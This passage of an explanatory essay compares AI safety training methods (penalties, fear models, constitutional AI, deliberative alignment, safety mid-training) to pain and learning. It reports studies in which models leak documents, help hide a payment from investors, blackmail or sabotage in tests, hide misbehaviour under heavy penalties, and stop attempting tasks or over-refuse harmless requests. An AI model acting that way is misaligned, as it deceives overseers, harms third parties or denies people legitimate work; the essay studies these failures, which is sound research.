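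Language models also fail to generalise. Claude 4 had learned to behave well in conversation but behaved less well when using an email account, and Mittal's models refused a harmful request more readily in plain English than in dialect. A model can also fail to consider a rule it has read. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 had read a lawyer's instruction not to send figures without her approval, but it still helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In a second run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused.

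A stated rule works when the model has the information needed to apply it. A model can check a password by comparing two strings in its context. It cannot check in the same way whether a request is harmful, or whether an email supposedly from a rival firm is genuine. In the blueprint scenario, models leaked documents although nothing in the emails proved who was asking. Like the password rule, "Wait until the soup has stood for ten minutes" works for a girl who cannot feel heat because it doesn't require a judgement she cannot make.

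Even a rule this simple works only if the model applies it. Sam and colleagues graded their 500 scenarios with a short program that looked for exact matches. A company could use a similar program to hold back the secret until the user types the right password, and then no wording of the request would get the model to reveal it early.

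## AI systems trained with penalties

A short program can guard a password, but developers cannot write one for most of the things they want a model to avoid. They can instead train the model to be less likely to do those things. One way is to use a trained penalty, which is a negative score given during training for an action the developers want to discourage.

### What a penalty changes

To train a language model with scores, developers give it a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Many now subtract the average score of a group of attempts at the same task from each attempt's score. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that the model learns nothing from this when every attempt scores the same. If four attempts to repair a program all fail and score 0, the average is 0 and so is every difference.

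If one of the four also deleted a user's files and the developers score it −1, the average becomes −0.25. The three harmless failures are then 0.25 above the average and the destructive one is 0.75 below it, so training makes deleting files less likely even though no attempt succeeded. An agent also learns nothing from a score for results alone when every attempt succeeds. For example, an agent that settles billing disputes by phone might always win, sometimes by calling outside business hours, and it would never learn to call only during those hours.

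Developers usually stop changing a model's weights once training ends, and the model receives no more penalties. If it starts deleting files while working for a customer, no signal interrupts it. Penalties therefore teach avoidance, as pain does, but don't interrupt harmful behavior as it happens. The closest human comparison is someone who felt ordinary pain for years and then lost the ability to feel it, because that person also learned to avoid dangers and now gets no signal when they meet one. However, the person's caution can fade with each painless contact, while the model's weights stay the same.

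Li and Shi want agents to keep learning from live phone calls, with a program penalising each broken rule. Even then, a penalty would affect only later calls. Penalties also train a model to avoid only the behaviour that the grader detects. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which strongly penalised models learned to hide their misbehaviour.

### A separate memory for harm

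Adding rewards and penalties into one score lets gains offset harm. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for fetching a parcel and loses 0.5 for damaging its arm on the way. Its total is 0.5, the same as for a safe trip with a parcel worth half as much. A robot that learns only from totals can't tell these trips apart, and a more valuable parcel would offset more damage. This matters if the damage can build up until the arm no longer works.

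Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, propose that people avoid this problem by learning about punishment separately. Their model has two learners. One estimates Q, the combined total of rewards and punishments that an action will bring. The other ignores rewards. From each outcome R it keeps only the harm,

p = −min(R, 0),

so an outcome of −0.5 gives p = 0.5, and an outcome of +1 gives p = 0. It uses these values to learn V_p, the pain it expects in a given situation. Rewards never enter this calculation, so however many parcels the robot delivers, V_p for the damaging route stays near 0.5. This is why later gains can't cancel early harm in the model.

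To choose an action, the model mixes the two estimates using a weight, ω, between 0 and 1:

score for withdrawing = (1 − ω)Q + ωV_p

score for anything else = (1 − ω)Q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q is 0.4 for going on and 0.2 for turning back, and that V_p is 0.5.

| ω | Score for going on | Score for turning back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Go on |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | Go on |
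| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Turn back |

A large reward can still outweigh the memory of harm, though it doesn't erase it. If Q for going on rose to 1, the model would favour going on unless ω was above about 0.6.

The weight ω rises with uncertainty. The model keeps a running average, Ω, of how wrong its predictions have been, in either direction, and sets ω = min(κΩ, 1), where κ is a scaling factor. Fear therefore has more influence in an unfamiliar place, where the model's predictions are poor, and less as they improve.

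Mahajan and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents in a grid of squares. The goal was worth 1 point, each painful square subtracted 0.1, and one move in ten went sideways by accident. Each agent had 1,000 rounds to learn, and the results are averages of ten runs. Raising a fixed ω as far as 0.5 reduced the total pain but meant the agent took more steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both pain and steps, because fear outweighed the goal and it kept wandering. The agent whose ω changed with uncertainty suffered almost as little pain as the one fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42, since the accidental moves never became predictable. The team tuned κ and one other setting for each grid, so the simulations show only that good settings exist.

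In another maze, such caution could keep agents from a larger reward. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, behind squares that inflicted at least 0.5 in pain. An agent without the fear memory chose the two about equally often, because the model discounts rewards that take longer to reach. Agents with a strong, constant fear learned little about the larger reward and settled for the smaller one. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some chronic pain works like this, when people avoid moving and so never discover that they can escape the pain.

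They then tested 28 healthy volunteers in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed colour, and the volunteer had about two seconds to touch it or pull back. For two of the four colours, the wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock, and the right choice prevented it 80 percent of the time throughout the experiment. For the other two, the shock came half the time whatever the volunteer did in the first half of the experiment, but became avoidable in the second half. Volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

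If fear pushes people to withdraw, they should sometimes pull back from a jellyfish they ought to touch, especially while the shocks are unpredictable. The volunteers' choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant sign of this. But when Mahajan and colleagues fitted several models to the data, the one with a changing ω fitted best. This evidence is indirect, and because the shocks only became more predictable during the session, a fear that faded with practice would look much the same. The team also accepts that a single learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

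For a person born without pain, p is 0 after every burn, so V_p stays at 0 and multiplying it by ω has no effect. An adult who loses feeling starts with a useful V_p. Rewards can't reduce it, but each painless contact does. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would halve after about seven contacts.

### Too much penalty, or too little

A penalty with no reward to balance it can stop an agent from acting at all. Li and Shi trained a language model to prove mathematical theorems, with a program checking every step. When training only penalized invalid steps, the model's success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. The easiest way to avoid invalid steps was not to try any, a problem Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

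Suppose an agent that attempts a task has a 30 percent chance of making a mistake, which loses 1 point. Trying then scores −0.3 on average, and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent also has a 50 percent chance of success, which earns 1 point, trying scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average and becomes the better choice. Similarly, a person who only got burned in the kitchen would learn to stay out, but hunger gives people a reason to go in.

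Li and Shi give four rules for designing a penalty.

| Rule | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress | The agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps |
| Keep rewarding the completed task | The agent falls into the inaction trap |
| Give credit for the right action as well as a penalty for the wrong one | The agent learns the rule more slowly and less reliably |
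| Make sure the right action occurs early in training, and that the agent can't cheat the check | The agent never earns the credit, or earns it without behaving well |

One experiment shows why the right action has to occur early. To write to a protected file, a model first had to read an access file and request permission. If it skipped either step, the computer reported that the write had succeeded but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule. Rewards didn't help either, because they can't reinforce a step that the model never takes. After one scripted demonstration during training, the model succeeded every time on new versions of the task. A write that fails but reports success is much like an injury that doesn't hurt, because neither the model nor the injured person learns from what ordinarily happens next.

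Li and Shi also tried letting a model judge its own compliance. It caught every violation, but about 6 percent of the violations it reported were false, and the model trained on those reports never completed the task. With a fixed program as judge, the average success rate was 33 percent. The three runs behind that average varied so much that they were probably one complete success and two complete failures, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result resembles what happened with Brand's patients, who stopped heeding an alarm that was sometimes wrong.

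Following all four rules, Li and Shi reduced an agent's harmful actions on a set of command-line tasks from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent also took about 13 useful actions per attempt instead of four, so it had not become passive. But this small model completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable agent would obey a rule when breaking it would help it succeed. Li works for Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for customers, and none of the experiments used live calls. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction.

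A penalty can also be too small. Suppose breaking a rule loses the agent 10 points, and the chance of breaking it follows the same formula as the chance of touching a hot pan. If breaking the rule completes a task worth 5 points, the agent breaks it about 12 percent of the time. That rises to 50 percent if the task is worth 10 points and 98 percent if it is worth 20. Brennan and colleagues make the general point that if a model weighs the task and the rule on one scale, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people would never approve of breaking it.

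One remedy is to limit harm separately from reward. Mahajan and Seymour describe methods that maximise reward only among the options whose total harm stays under a limit. With a limit of 1, the agent would reject a task that does 2 units of harm even if it earned 1,000 points. To set such a limit, developers must be able to measure the harm, which is as hard as detecting it for a penalty. Brennan and colleagues add that an absolute ban can have bad consequences if the ban is a mistake.

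### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

When a careful person eventually burns a hand, the pain reminds them of the danger. An AI agent trained with penalties can forget a danger because it has been avoiding it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in agents that learned simple games, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*.

These agents learned from a store of recent experience. If the store holds the last 10,000 steps and the agent last crashed a car 10,001 steps ago, the store contains no crashes. The network uses the same weights to value every situation, so each update on safe driving can also shift the network's estimate of how bad a crash would be, and nothing in the store corrects the shift. Eventually the agent returns to the danger, crashes and learns to avoid it again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it leaves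 the store along with the crash. Maass's simulated floor layers who remembered only last year went back to kneeling in much the same way.

Lipton and colleagues compared this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians occasionally to remember not to. Their remedy was a separate network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. They trained it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations and never discarded the dangerous ones, which was practical because catastrophes were rare. Then they subtracted λF from the value the agent was learning to expect, where λ sets the strength of the fear. If a move would normally be worth 5, λ is 10 and F is 0.6, the agent learns a value of 5 − 6 = −1 and avoids the move without crashing again.

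They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best possible strategy spends at most a share ε of its time near danger, a perfectly accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1 percent, the reduction is at most 0.005.

In the simplest games, agents with the fear model learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they scored higher and lost fewer lives. The fear had to start early enough, because if the model predicted only a step or two ahead, its warning came when the catastrophe was already inevitable. Heat pain has a similar margin, since it usually begins a few degrees below the temperature at which skin starts to break down.

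Lipton and colleagues used the fear model only to change what the agent learned. A developer could also keep the model running after training and stop the agent whenever the model's estimate, F, got too high. This would provide the interruption that an ordinary penalty lacks, if F stayed accurate in situations missing from the fear model's training data.

AI systems can keep causing accidents even while they are still penalized for them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action in a game. When the blocking stopped and the only deterrent was a loss of points, the agent avoided most catastrophes, but the rate settled above zero. Even with blocking in place, an agent playing Pong attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games. Attempts became rarer only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, so continued learning was part of the problem.

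Developers often train a model on new tasks after teaching it to behave well. Brennan and colleagues modelled this with an agent that counts how often people have rewarded good conduct and how often they have rewarded finishing the task. Suppose the counts are 90 and 10, and the agent chooses each option in proportion to its count. If only the task earns rewards from then on, the counts become equal after 80 more lessons, or after 800 if they started at 900 and 100. However, the agent starts breaking rules more often well before that point. Starting from 90 and 10, it would choose the task over good conduct 36 percent of the time after 40 lessons. If it remembered only its last 100 lessons, the counts would be equal after about 45.

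Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks and don't claim that commercial language models work the same way. But their model suggests that how well an AI system keeps a lesson depends on how much experience supported it and what training came next.

### Training on the rules themselves

A penalty signals to a model that an action was bad but not why. Developers can also base training on a written rule, so that the model no longer needs the rule in its instructions.

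Anthropic introduced an early version, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a list of written principles, and rewrote them. Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then judged which of two answers better followed the principles, and Anthropic used these judgements to score answers in further training. People wrote the principles but did not have to label harmful answers. Anthropic reported that the resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

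In deliberative alignment, a 2024 method, OpenAI taught models the text of its safety rules and trained them to recall and reason about the relevant ones before answering. OpenAI reported that the models resisted more attempts to trick them and refused fewer harmless requests. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms, this would be a gain in sensitivity, which clearer prompt wording did not reliably produce.

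Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* has since compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. It measured how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests that gave them a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size, in tokens | Approximate rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22 percent |
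| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3 percent |
| More of the examples with explanations | 85 million | 1 percent |
| Conversations advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1 percent |

In the advice conversations, a person faced the temptation and the AI only gave advice, so they were the least like the tests. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. They also produced the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

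The reasons may not explain all of the improvement, because the better examples also differed in other ways. Claude drafted each answer in the advice conversations and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. Rewriting could have improved the reasoning, the advice or both. The results also come from Anthropic, which makes the model and says its tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they don't cover.

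Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training with scores. The later training also aimed to make the model harmless, so it was an easier test than training on unrelated tasks.

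However, the training did not carry over equally to all scenarios. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic suggests that the model then fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

Reasons can also determine what a model learns from the same examples. A preference for a cheap local cheese, for instance, could come from caring about prices or about local producers. Anthropic describes an experiment in which different models read documents giving different reasons for a set of cheese preferences, then all received identical training on those preferences. Each model applied the values it had read about to unfamiliar subjects such as art and transport. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the researchers think that examples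 alone show a model what to do but not why, so it fails in new situations.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tested whether such lessons survive later training that doesn't mention safety. They started with small models that had learned only to predict text. Each model wrote documents about a pool of 185,000 harmful and ordinary requests, setting out what the user wanted, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. The models then trained on these documents and on worked answers by learning to predict the text, with no penalties. For the model with 4 billion weights, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 34.1 to 6.6 percent, and scores on general tasks improved.

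Zhao and colleagues then trained this model further, scoring it only on general tasks. It ended up 1.4 points less safe than when the later training included safety examples and rewards. The difference was 13.2 points for a model trained without the special documents and answers. When the team didn't use the worked answers until the stage in which developers usually teach a model to follow instructions, 22.8 percent of harmful requests still succeeded, the same as with standard training.

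The share of harmful requests in the special training also mattered. When the training used only harmful requests, none of the harmful requests in the tests succeeded, but the model also refused many harmless ones and did worse on general tasks, much as a penalty alone leads to inaction. The best share was 25 percent.

These methods differ in how well their effects carry over to new situations. Li and Shi's penalties taught models to avoid actions that a program could identify. In airline customer service, where the main difficulty was working out what the customer wanted, such rules never did better on average than scoring only the result. In Anthropic's tests, examples of good behaviour had little effect even on similar temptations, while explanations changed what the model did in situations that looked quite different. The lessons in Zhao and colleagues' study persisted through later training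 on other tasks. The three teams used different models and tests, so we can't use their results to rank the methods. A fair comparison would train separate copies of one model with penalties, examples or explanations, give them all the same later training, and test them on the same unfamiliar tasks.
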